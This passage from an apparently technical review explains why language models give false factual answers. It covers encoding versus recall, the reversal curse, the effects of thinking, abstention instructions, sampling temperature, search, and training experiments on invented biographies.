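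| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 6.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 | 4.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 23.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63.8 | 23.6 | 7.4 | 32.8 | 35.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9 | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 85.2 |

Without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 25.8% of the facts even though it had encoded them, and GPT-5 failed to recall 33.7%. With thinking, the figures fell to 10.9% and 12.2%. In nearly all of these cases, the models gave a false answer instead of declining to answer.

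By this measure, missing knowledge explains few of the strongest models' errors. Of the facts that Gemini 3 Pro did not know even with thinking, 87% were recall failures. Calderon and colleagues describe encoding as nearly saturated, at 95% to 98% of facts for GPT-5 and Gemini 3, but the newer GPT-5.2 encoded only 92.1%.

Among the Gemma 3 models, the share of facts that the model failed to encode fell from 85.2% at 1 billion parameters to 23.1% at 27 billion. The share that it had encoded but could not recall directly rose from 13.5% to 40.2%. The researchers conclude that larger models store more facts but do not necessarily get better at recalling them.

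That second share rises partly because a larger model has encoded more facts that it can fail to recall. Direct recall of encoded facts also improved with size but remained poor, going from about 6% in the 1B model to 24% in the 4B model, 37% in the 12B model and 47% in the 27B model.

### Rare subjects

In strong models, a subject's popularity affects recall much more than storage. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed pages and 99.5% of those from the most-viewed, a gap of 5 percentage points. Of the facts it had stored, it directly recalled 63.3% from the least-viewed pages and 84.6% from the most-viewed, a gap of 21 points. The recall gap was larger than the storage gap in 10 of the 13 models. The exceptions were the three smallest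 Gemma models, which had not stored many of the rarer facts.

Earlier researchers, including Kandpal and colleagues, mostly attributed errors on rare facts to models failing to learn them. That explanation still fits small models. For the largest ones, WikiProfile suggests that training usually leaves some trace of a rare fact, but that a short question often doesn't elicit it.

Gemini 3 Pro failed to encode 5.5% of the rarer facts and 0.5% of the popular ones. This 5-point gap understates the effect of rarity on storage, because the model passes nearly all the encoding tests, which leaves little room for a difference. Encoding failures were 11 times as common for rarer facts, while recall failures were only 2.4 times as common (36.7% against 15.4%). However, storage failures are now too few to account for most of the errors.

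### The reversal curse

Recall also depends on which of a fact's two details the question asks for. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Reversal Curse* that a model trained on "A is B" often can't produce A when asked about B. They trained GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities, so the model couldn't have learned those facts from other text. Each fact appeared in 30 different wordings, with its two details always in the same order.

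In one set of training facts, the description came first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is called Uriah Hawthorne". The model was right 96.7% of the time when a question gave the description and asked for the name, but 0.1% of the time when a question gave the name and asked for the description. In another set, the name came first, and accuracy was 50.0% in the trained direction and zero in reverse. On these reversed questions, the model gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random name from the training set. It could easily reverse a fact if the sentence stating it was in the prompt.

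The pretraining loss may explain this failure. A sentence that mentions "Abyssal Melodies" before "Uriah Hawthorne" trains the model to predict the name from the title, but not the title from the name. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) tested this explanation with training methods that hide words anywhere in a sentence and have the model restore them. Models trained this way could answer some or all reversed questions. But when training never hid the name that a reversed question asked for, accuracy fell to 0% on all three sets of facts tested.

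Real facts show a similar pattern. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it named them 79% of the time. Given those parents' names, it identified the celebrity only 33% of the time. For instance, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but failed to name Cruise as her son. This evidence is weaker than the experiment with invented celebrities, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order occurs in GPT-4's training text. OpenAI may also have trained the model to withhold information about private people. But Llama models without post-training showed the same imbalance, so such training can't be the whole explanation.

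More training text doesn't remove the reversal curse, according to Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*. Most facts appear rarely, so many will occur in only one order however much text developers collect. Changes to training can help. Golovneva and colleagues trained models on reversed text as well as ordinary text, keeping names intact. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed the training data for a one-billion-parameter model and raised its success on reversal tasks from near zero to 50%. The reversal curse therefore results from how developers usually train these models, not from a fixed limit of the design.

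In WikiProfile, the difference between direct and reverse questions was much smaller than in the experiment with invented celebrities, probably because other documents in the training text state many of these facts in the opposite order. Without thinking, GPT-5 passed both direct questions on 82.9% of the facts it had encoded and both reverse questions on 74.0%. Every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on the reverse questions.

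Reverse questions were no longer harder than direct ones when the models could choose from four options. They were easier for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have stored the link in both directions and that the reversal curse is a failure of recall.

The multiple-choice result doesn't show that the model has a stored link from the Boardwalk to Oasis. If "Oasis" is one of the options, the model can recognise the match using its link from Oasis to the Boardwalk. Coda-Forno and colleagues found signs that the two directions are stored separately even in models that can answer reversed questions. The internal states for a fact and its reverse stayed far apart. Their models were small, with at most 4 billion parameters, and learned mostly invented facts.

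Some reverse questions may also have easier options. The question about Love and Money mentions Friends Again, which is one of the wrong answers, so a model can rule it out just by reading the question.

### How much of the gap comes from the definitions

WikiProfile's standard for knowledge is much stricter than its standard for encoding. A model must answer all four questions correctly to know a fact, but it only has to pass one of two tasks to encode it. If a model had an independent 95% chance of passing each task or question, it would meet the encoding standard 99.8% of the time and the knowledge standard only 81% of the time. The results would show a recall gap of 18 points even though the model was equally good at every task.

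The real questions aren't independent, since each pair asks for the same answer in different words, so the actual effect of the definitions is probably smaller. The researchers also compared the two kinds of wording in 104 statistical tests and found no significant differences. But those tests compare overall results, and a model could do equally well with both wordings while failing on different facts.

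About half of GPT-5's apparent recall problem comes from the strict definition, which requires it to answer reverse questions as well as direct ones. It passed all four questions on about 65% of the facts it had encoded and failed on the other 35%. If WikiProfile had used only direct questions, GPT-5 would have failed on about 17%, which is still a substantial share. Combining the 65% figure with its results for each direction shows that it answered reliably in at least one direction for about 92% of the encoded facts.

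The main findings held when the researchers changed several of their choices. They tried five other pass marks, and the strongest models encoded nearly all the facts even at 99%. But a higher mark makes every task stricter, so encoding still has the advantage that a model needs to pass only one encoding task. The difference between direct and reverse questions also remained when the researchers included facts the models had not encoded, and when they compared answers of the same type, such as people or places.

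Faulty questions would also look like recall failures. Calderon and colleagues read 237 facts on which four leading models had all failed at least one task and removed 43. They then checked 50 facts that three of the four models had got wrong and found three more errors. Errors at that rate could explain a small part of Gemini 3 Pro's recall failures, but not most of them.

A harder problem is that the text before the missing detail may help the model work it out. If a page says Oasis formed in Manchester, a Manchester club is a good guess. The researchers had a language model remove facts that were easy to guess, such as the country of an airline based in Johannesburg. But one example of a suitable fact in their instructions is a sentence about a stadium in Athens that hosted the ceremonies of the first modern Olympics. A model that had learned where those Games took place could complete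 that sentence without having stored it.

Gemma 3 1B encoded only 14.3% of the facts, so the text rarely gives the answer away completely. But larger models know more about related subjects, so they can make better guesses from the same text. Turning thinking off during the encoding tasks prevents long chains of inference, but not well-informed guesses. A stronger check would use pages about events after a model's training ended, because any success on those would have to come from the surrounding text alone.

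"Encoded" therefore means that a model can produce a fact when given strong hints, some of which may point to the answer. The 98% figure also applies to a favourable set of facts. The researchers took them from the openings of pages because they wanted facts that models had probably stored. Tommy Morgan's harmonica credit is in a list of musicians, so a model may be much less likely to have stored it.

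### A hint of one token

In a separate experiment, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tested a much smaller hint in *On the Tip of the Tongue*. They started each reply with the first token of the right answer and let the model continue. For the harmonica question, that token would be "Tom" or "Tommy". They tested 16 open-weight Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, with up to 72 billion parameters, on TriviaQA and two similar sets of questions, and included five worked examples in the prompts.

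The first token alone, given as a hint, corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors on answers at least two tokens long. In all but the three weakest models, the share was 40% to 50%. A random token made every model less accurate. For Llama 3.1 8B, the first token corrected more errors than all longer hints combined, which suggests that many wrong answers go wrong at the first word.

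The first token of an answer also gives away information. Someone who knows only that the 1900 Olympics took place in a city beginning with "P" can guess Paris. To allow for this, Sok and colleagues compared the correct first token with an incorrect one that suited the same type of answer and that the model had given about the same probability. They used questions for which the correct first token was not among the model's most probable ones. If the model were only guessing from the hint, it should be equally confident after either token. The four models tested were more confident after the correct token in 60% to 67% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

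That is good evidence that the models had stored something about many of these answers, but the preference is modest, so some of the corrected errors were probably lucky guesses. The result also doesn't provide a way to find the right answer. When the researchers had Llama 3.1 8B complete an answer from each of 36 possible first characters and kept the one it was most confident in, accuracy improved only slightly. The model was usually more confident in its original wrong answer.

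The models also corrected many of the same errors when they reasoned before answering. In 16 attempts with step-by-step reasoning, Llama 3.1 8B got at least one right answer to 77% of the questions whose answers the first token had corrected, compared with 59% of all the questions it had originally missed.

### Why thinking helps with one-step facts

Thinking helps models recall facts, even though naming the club where Oasis first played doesn't take intermediate steps as a mathematics problem does. In WikiProfile, models trained to think recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts that they couldn't recall directly, including 58% for Gemini 3 Pro and 64% for GPT-5. They recovered 5% to 20% of the facts they had not encoded. The net benefit is slightly smaller, because these figures don't subtract the few facts that the models lost when they thought.

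Thinking helped most where models recalled facts worst without it. GPT-5 gained 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which reduced the gap between them from 9 points to 2. For Gemini 3 Pro, the recall gap between popular and little-read pages fell from 21 points to 12.5.

Calderon and colleagues considered three ways thinking might help. It might make a model's answers more varied, so that at least one of the eight is more likely to be right. It might also let the model infer the fact from other facts, or help it recall a fact it has stored. More variety should make right answers less consistent, but most of the models trained to think became more consistent. Gemma 3 models, which the researchers simply told to think step by step, often became less consistent, giving at least one right answer to more questions but answering fewer correctly every time.

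Inference is harder to separate from recall. The researchers favour recall as the explanation because the facts take only one step and thinking mostly recovered facts that the models had encoded. They acknowledge that inference could produce part of the same pattern, since a model that hasn't stored a fact may also lack the related facts it would need to infer it. Encoded facts may also be easier.

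*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B with thinking on and off, taking up to 100 answers to each question. With thinking on, the models gave right answers that they almost never gave with it off. In some cases the share of questions with at least one right answer nearly doubled. Thinking did not help more on questions that needed several steps than on simple ones, although there were too few multi-step questions for a precise comparison.

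Part of the benefit comes from extra computation, regardless of what the thinking contains. Each token a model reads or generates requires another pass through the network, and later tokens can use the results. To isolate this effect, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. The table shows the percentage of single answers that were correct on SimpleQA Verified and on EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions built from templates.

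| What came before the answer | SimpleQA Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| No thinking | 20.6 | 45.7 |
| Repeated filler | 26.2 | 55.4 |
| Ordinary thinking | 27.9 | 56.9 |

For single answers, meaningless filler gave most of the improvement. A single "Let me think." helped less, so the length of the filler mattered. On SimpleQA Verified, results improved with up to about 2,000 tokens and got worse beyond 4,000.

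In one case, the question was when Mary Engle Pennington, an American chemist, entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. Without thinking, the model answered 2019. With thinking, it gave the right year, 2018, although it had only restated the question and planned a web search it couldn't carry out. It also answered 2018 when filler of the same length replaced the thinking.

Filler never fully matched real thinking when the researchers allowed many attempts, so the content of the thinking must matter too. They extracted the facts that the model had mentioned while thinking, removed any that revealed the answer, and put the rest in the prompt with thinking turned off. These facts recovered most of the benefit. For example, the model named Jitari Malla when asked for the tenth king of Nepal without these facts. It correctly named Birendra when the prompt listed the first nine kings. Filler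 of the same length led it to name the seventh king.

### False statements in the thinking

The facts a model lists while thinking come from the same imperfect memory as its answers. Gekhman and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash with web search to check each of these facts. On SimpleQA Verified, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time when all the checked facts were true and 26.4% of the time when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

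Hard questions could cause both false statements and false answers, so the researchers also compared different attempts at the same question. They plotted accuracy after false statements against accuracy after true ones and fitted a line. The slope would be 1 if false statements made no difference. It was 0.84 on SimpleQA Verified and 0.86 on EntityQuestions. False answers were thus more common after false statements even on the same question, but much of the original difference probably came from the questions' difficulty. The researchers didn't insert the false statements, so an attempt that starts badly could produce both a false statement and a false answer without one causing the other.

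Keeping only attempts whose intermediate statements were all true would have raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. Checking those statements requires a web search, so the method can't improve closed-book answers as it stands. The researchers suggest rewarding true intermediate statements during training instead.

Longer thinking does not reliably improve accuracy further, and it can increase hallucination. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, varied how long 14 models thought about closed-book questions, including those in SimpleQA and FACTS Parametric. Most models became no more accurate with more thinking. On SimpleQA, GPT-5 mini's share of wrong answers rose by more than 15 points as its thinking grew from about 300 tokens to 3,300. The share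 for gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, rose by 25 points.

Most of the additional errors came from questions that the models had previously declined to answer. For gpt-oss-20b on SimpleQA, the share was 95%. In one case, the model first wrote that a researcher had received an honour "maybe in 2005", then invented supporting details and finally wrote that it was "fairly sure" of the wrong year. In two models, more thinking reduced false answers, but mainly because they abstained more often.

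These results are compatible with the gains in WikiProfile. Zhao, Hooi and Ng mostly compared shorter with longer thinking, and they note that some thinking can still be better than none. They also argue that thinking can't add information about an arbitrary fact beyond what the model already contains. That limits how much thinking can help with facts the model never stored, but it could still help the model recall stored ones.

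### Training a model to think for recall

Developers usually train models to reason using mathematics and programming problems, which may not teach them to recall stored facts well. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) found a sign of this in four models that already reason before answering. Adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised accuracy on TriviaQA and Natural Questions by an average of 0.8 points but did not consistently help with mathematics.

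They then used reinforcement learning to train gpt-oss-20b on TriviaQA, rewarding right answers without judging the thinking. The table shows the percentage of right answers on TriviaQA and on three question sets not used in training.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 60.1 | 70.0 |
| Natural Questions | 30.7 | 34.9 |
| HotpotQA | 25.5 | 27.6 |
| SimpleQA | 3.5 | 4.1 |

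Training the model to imitate its own successful attempts raised its TriviaQA score only to 63.8%, less than reinforcement learning did. But reinforcement learning improved scores much less on the other tests, and its gain on SimpleQA was small enough to be due to chance. Better recall may not help much with obscure facts that a model of this size has probably not stored.

The model may not have learned to think better. Its average thinking length rose slightly, from 94 tokens to 107, but Ma and Hewitt saw no consistent improvement in the content. Often the trained model just stated the right answer earlier. The reward may also have encouraged guessing, because it was zero for both wrong answers and "I don't know".

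## What changes when the prompt changes

A model may give more false answers when a question comes without examples or instructions. If a better prompt removed most false answers, the bare question would be the main problem. Researchers have tested this by giving the same model the same questions and changing the text around them.

### Worked examples

The best-known comparison of zero-shot and few-shot prompts is *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which tested GPT-3 closed-book with zero, one and 64 examples in the prompt. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

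| Examples in the prompt | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3 | 14.6 |
| One | 68.0 | 23.0 |
| 64 | 71.2 | 29.9 |

The examples doubled the score on Natural Questions, but some of that gain probably came from showing GPT-3 the answer format. GPT-3 had not been post-trained as an assistant, and a reply counted only if it matched a reference answer. A few examples show that the reply should be "Tommy Morgan" rather than a sentence about him. They may also have helped GPT-3 recall facts, but these scores can't separate the two effects.

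Current assistants can already answer questions without being shown how, so examples should help them less. Researchers still use examples to control the form of the reply. *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci, 2025) puts two examples before each question to keep the answers short.

Examples certainly don't eliminate false answers, which were common in the *HACK* experiments even though the prompts included three.

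Adding examples to the prompt has also had little effect on abstention. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) compared zero-shot and few-shot prompts on medical multiple-choice questions and found a negligible increase in abstention. Multiple-choice questions include the right answer, so they are a poor test of recall. In *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* (2025), abstention results varied with the choice of a single example. An example answered with "I don't know" might have a larger effect, because it shows that abstaining is acceptable, but neither comparison isolates that effect.

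### Permission to say "I don't know"

An explicit instruction changes much more. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave three models PopQA questions, first on their own and then with an instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain. The table shows the results as rounded percentages of all questions, calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Prompt | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
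|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Question only | 45 | 52 | 3 |
| GPT-5 mini | With instruction | 23 | 6 | 71 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Question only | 56 | 44 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | With instruction | 48 | 23 | 30 |
| Llama 3 8B | Question only | 31 | 66 | 4 |
| Llama 3 8B | With instruction | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The instruction removed nearly nine-tenths of GPT-5 mini's wrong answers, but also half of its right ones. GPT-5 mini avoided about two wrong answers for every right answer it lost and Gemini avoided nearly three, while Llama stopped answering. If GPT-5 mini and Gemini had declined questions at random, the figures would have been about 1.1 and 0.8, so both had some ability to tell which answers were doubtful.

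An example with invented numbers shows why some loss is unavoidable. Suppose a well-calibrated model answers 100 questions, with 90% confidence in 50 of its answers, 50% confidence in 30 and 10% confidence in 20.

| Questions it answers | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 62 | 38 |
| Those with at least 50% confidence | 60 | 20 |
| Only those with 90% confidence | 45 | 5 |

If the model declines the 20 questions it is least certain about, it avoids 18 wrong answers and loses two right ones. Declining the next 30 avoids 15 wrong answers but loses 15 right ones. To avoid the last five wrong answers, the model would have to lose 45 right ones.

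When a model should abstain depends on how serious an error is. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a scoring rule in which, at a threshold of 85%, a right answer earns 0.15 points, a wrong answer loses 0.85 and an abstention scores zero. Under that rule, the three policies in the table would score −23, −8 and 2.5.

### Stated penalties and thresholds

An instruction to answer only when sure leaves "sure" undefined. A stated penalty or confidence threshold should tell the model where to stop, and leading models do make some use of it, although they still answer too often when the penalty is high. When Kalai and colleagues scored SimpleQA with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, stating that rule in the prompt raised the average score per question for all four models:

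| Model | Rule not stated | Rule stated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Stating that errors cost nothing drew out right answers that Claude Opus 4.5 had withheld, raising its accuracy from 37% to 46%.

Smaller open models hardly respond to the threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 500 questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. The prompts stated the threshold and the credit for abstaining, and some also limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain". The table gives the average percentage of questions on which the models abstained.

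| Stated threshold | Without the "I abstain" line | With the line |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 54 |
| 50% | 24 | 93 |
| 75% | 20 | 91 |
| 90% | 19 | 92 |

Adding the line at a threshold of 75% raised abstention by 71 points. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should also have made the models more cautious, but abstention fell slightly, with or without the line. Abstention of 93% leaves little room for an increase, but four other models that abstained on 38% to 66% of questions with the line also barely responded to a higher threshold.

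The models' decisions were also sometimes inconsistent. Without the line, they declined an average of 13.5% of the questions at one threshold but answered them at a stricter one. A model that followed the rule and had fixed confidence in its answers would never do this.

A model might ignore the threshold because it doesn't know how likely its answer is to be right, so Moon put that probability in the prompt. If an answer has a stated 70% chance of being correct, a model following the rule should give it at a threshold of 50% and withhold it at 90%. The 12 versions averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule perfectly. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did much better on this test, but how often they abstained on ordinary questions still hardly changed with the threshold.

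Zong and colleagues found a similar pattern with GPT-5 mini when they told the model how many points each outcome earned. With 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining, the model should answer if its confidence is above 70%. Raising the penalty to 100 points moves that threshold to 99.4%, but the share of the model's answers that were wrong stayed at about 42%. Raising the reward for abstaining to 40 points cut that share to 28.5%. The model should then have abstained every time, since no answer could earn more than 1 point, but it still answered some questions.

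*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) varied only the size of the penalty in the prompt. According to Moon, models abstained at nearly the same rate throughout. Models seem to respond more to being offered the option to abstain, and to how attractive that option sounds, than to the size of the penalty.

### Applying the threshold outside the model

A developer can instead have the model answer every question, estimate the model's confidence in each answer and discard the answers below the threshold. Moon did this with P(True), the probability the model assigns to its answer being true, after adjusting it to match accuracy on questions with known answers. The table compares this with the "I abstain" line at a threshold of 50%. The figures are approximate percentages of all questions, calculated from the published averages.

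| Method | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I abstain" line | 6 | 1 | 93 |
| Filter on adjusted P(True) | 33 | 13 | 54 |

When told never to abstain, the same models got about 47% right. The line therefore suppressed nearly all of their correct answers, while the filter kept about two-thirds. The filter's advantage depended on adjusting it with suitable questions. When Moon adjusted it on TriviaQA and used it on PopQA at a threshold of 75%, it did worse than the line.

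Asking a model to state its confidence can also make it decline fewer questions. Zong and colleagues used a prompt that asked for a confidence figure, announced how answers would be scored, and listed five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. Llama 3 8B answered 45% of the questions under this prompt, compared with 0.2% under the simple instruction, though about half of its answers were wrong. When they dropped the confidence request for GPT-5 mini, the share of questions it answered fell from 56% to 25%. But with that model, discarding the answers with the lowest stated confidence worked slightly better than the full prompt when both kept the same number of answers.

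### Sensitivity to wording

Two instructions with the same meaning can lead to very different abstention rates. With the 75% threshold, Moon's original wording led to 20% abstention, and two paraphrases led to 35% and 10%. Adding a request for a brief reply reduced abstention to 9%. A line that permitted abstention without mentioning a threshold raised it to 55%.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* describes a similar problem with multiple-choice questions. The prompt told models to answer if their confidence was above a threshold and otherwise to choose an option that requested help. With wording that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B requested help on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases, and with 13 of them Gemma requested help on more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%. They used the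 most effective paraphrase in their main experiment, so Gemma's results there reflect a carefully chosen prompt.

Testers' instructions can therefore affect published error rates. Epoch AI, a research group that runs Haas and colleagues' SimpleQA Verified on new models, adds a short prompt to discourage them from declining to answer. The prompt begins, "This is a guessing game, not a test." The share of wrong answers in those runs is not comparable with the share in runs that give the model only the question.

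Kim, Gal and colleagues found that rewording a question can also correct a wrong answer. But a user who doesn't know the right answer can't tell which wording produced it.

### Sampling temperature

Some false answers come from the random choice of tokens. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely token instead. For the harmonica question, this prevents the wrong answer "Charlie" if "Tommy" is the most likely first token, but it produces "Charlie" every time if "Charlie" is the most likely.

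Fastowski and colleagues measured how quickly right answers become wrong as the temperature rises. They tested GPT-4o mini and four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on SQuAD, TriviaQA and HotpotQA. For each model and test, they chose 1,000 questions that the model answered correctly at temperature zero, then asked each one ten times at every temperature from 0.2 to 2, in steps of 0.2. Accuracy fell for every model, and the smaller Llama models lost more than 60% of their accuracy in some cases.

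Accuracy could only fall in this experiment because it started at 100%. The researchers had removed the questions that a model initially got wrong, so they couldn't count errors that randomness would have corrected. The highest temperatures tested were also well above the default of 1.

Judging by the researchers' robustness score, models still get many facts right even at those settings. For each fact, *H* measures how widely the model's probability is spread over its ten most likely tokens, from 0 (certain) to 1. A fact breaks at temperature *t*, the lowest at which fewer than half of the ten replies are right. In the basic version, the score is (*f* + 1)/(*f* + 2), where *f* = (1 − *H*)(*t* + 1) − *H*/(*t* + 1). A fact that breaks at a temperature of 2 or below can score at most 0.8, and one that never breaks scores 1. GPT-4o mini averaged 0.92, so at least 60% of its facts never broke.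 Llama 3.2 3B averaged 0.76.

People's names were the least robust answers, and numbers were the most robust. Fastowski and colleagues suggest that this is because a name usually takes more tokens, and each token is another chance to go wrong. A high temperature is therefore riskiest when the answer is a person's name, such as a musician's.

Random sampling can't explain most errors, though. Moon's models always picked the most likely token and, when told not to abstain, still failed on about half the questions.

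### Search and supplied passages

Search changes the task from recalling a fact to finding and reading it. To measure its effect, researchers need to ask the same questions with and without search. FACTS Parametric and FACTS Search, from Cheng and colleagues, use different questions, so the gap between a model's two scores doesn't measure how much search helps. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 63.2% on Parametric and 63.9% on Search, while Claude 4.5 Opus scored 30.6% and 73.2%. Search may still help Gemini, despite its nearly equal scores.

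SimpleQA Verified offers a fairer comparison. Models scored nearly perfectly on it with search and other tools, while the best of them got only 55% right from memory. This improvement is much larger than any instruction produced, and it doesn't require losing right answers. The test may somewhat overstate the benefit of search, since people found the answers to its questions on the web, and the public test questions are now online too.

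Weaker models benefit less from a passage in the prompt. Pythia still got most TriviaQA questions wrong after searching its training text, and nanochat often failed even with the right passage in the prompt. With a passage supplied, models like these no longer have to recall the answer, but they sometimes fail to read it correctly from the text.

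## Training experiments on how false answers arise

Researchers can train a model on text about invented people, so that they know every sentence the model has seen about each person. They can then separate the effect of repeating a fact from the effect of stating it in varied wording, which they can't do with ordinary web text.

### Learning a text without learning its facts

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and gave each a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. One six-sentence biography begins "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996" and later says that she worked at Meta Platforms. They trained a small model from scratch on all the biographies. They then fine-tuned it, or trained it further on a smaller set of examples, with questions about half of the people and tested it with questions about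 the other half.

The model had learned the biographies almost perfectly. Given the text before any detail, it predicted the first token of that detail more than 99% of the time. Yet it answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. It did best on birth dates, at 33%, because the birth date always came straight after the name. Even a model with 682 million parameters failed after 1,350 passes through the biographies.

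Variety did solve it. The table shows the percentage of test questions answered correctly by the smaller model.

| Text about each person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One biography | 9.7 |
| Five biographies in different wording, same sentence order | 41 |
| One biography with its sentences in five different orders | 70 |
| Five biographies in different wording and order | 96.6 |

When the text never changes, a model can learn to predict "Meta Platforms" from the birth date, university and other details that come before it, without linking the employer to the name. A question that gives only the name lacks those cues. To check this explanation, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to read the employer from the model's internal state at different points in a biography. When the model had been trained on one fixed biography per person, the classifier's accuracy was about 2% until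 just before the employer appeared. When the model had been trained on five varied biographies per person, the classifier identified the employer nearly every time as soon as the model had read the name.

The errors of the model trained on fixed biographies would count as recall failures in WikiProfile, so the experiment shows one way training can produce them. Frontier models are unlikely to fail this badly, because the web describes most notable people in several ways. Accuracy also rose for invented people with fixed biographies when others had varied ones. But a minor fact, such as who played harmonica on a theme song, may have appeared in only one or two wordings.

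Including questions in the first stage of training also helped. A model trained simultaneously on the biographies and on questions about half of the people answered 86.6% of the test questions correctly, even with one biography per person. However, questions made up about 80% of the entries in that training text, far more than in ordinary web text.

### How much a model can store

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, estimated how much factual information a model can hold. They trained models on up to 20 million invented people, calculated the minimum number of bits needed to store what each model had learned, and divided by its number of parameters. Models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit per parameter when it appeared 100 times.

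At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li believe this is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks, which they estimate together contain about 20 billion words. The comparison is rough because nobody has measured how many bits of knowledge those words contain.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated a higher capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter, using models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. They measured how much random data a model can memorise, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li used facts about people. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) treats the two estimates as a range of 2 to 4 bits and uses the link between size and factual knowledge to estimate the size of closed commercial models.

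If these estimates hold for much larger models, the leading ones have ample capacity to store what Wikipedia contains, but they learn it alongside a great deal of other text. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part useful text with seven parts junk, models stored 20 times less of the useful knowledge if each fact appeared 100 times, but only 1.3 times less if each appeared 1,000 times. The junk therefore mostly displaced the rarer facts. Starting each useful passage with a marker, much like putting "wikipedia.org" at the top of every Wikipedia paragraph, reduced the 20-fold loss to twofold.

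The repetition counts from small models are a poor guide to frontier models. They suggest that a model would store few facts like a session musician's credit, which probably appears far fewer than 100 times in any training text, but the strongest models had encoded nearly all the facts in WikiProfile. Larger models probably need fewer repetitions, and other pages may repeat the WikiProfile facts often because they came from the openings of Wikipedia pages. Models of any size are still likely to have the most trouble with rare facts.

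### False answers appear along with knowledge

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, tracked a model with 44 million parameters as it learned invented biographies that never repeated the same text. It went through three phases:

1. It quickly learned which answers are common overall, such as which cities people tend to be born in.
2. Its performance then stopped improving, and it still knew nothing about particular people. This phase lasted almost in proportion to the number of people in the training text.
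3. It began to link individual people with their details.

As soon as the third phase began, the model started making confident false predictions about people it had never seen. A well-calibrated model would have used the overall frequencies, as this one had in the second phase. One likely reason it didn't is that every person in the training text appeared repeatedly, so confident guesses about unseen people never increased the training loss. Web text keeps introducing new people, which should somewhat discourage such guesses. The model was also less confident about unseen people than about those it had learned, so its confidence still partly indicated what it had learned.

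Zucchet and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on biographies of new people. Within a few hundred steps, it lost much of what it had learned about the original people, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing the old biographies back in helped it recover but didn't prevent the initial loss.

### Fine-tuning on facts the model doesn't know

Post-training often includes fine-tuning on example answers written by people or by other models. Some of those answers contain facts the model never learned in pretraining, and several researchers had suspected that imitating such answers teaches a model to make things up. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* using real facts and PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model from 2023.

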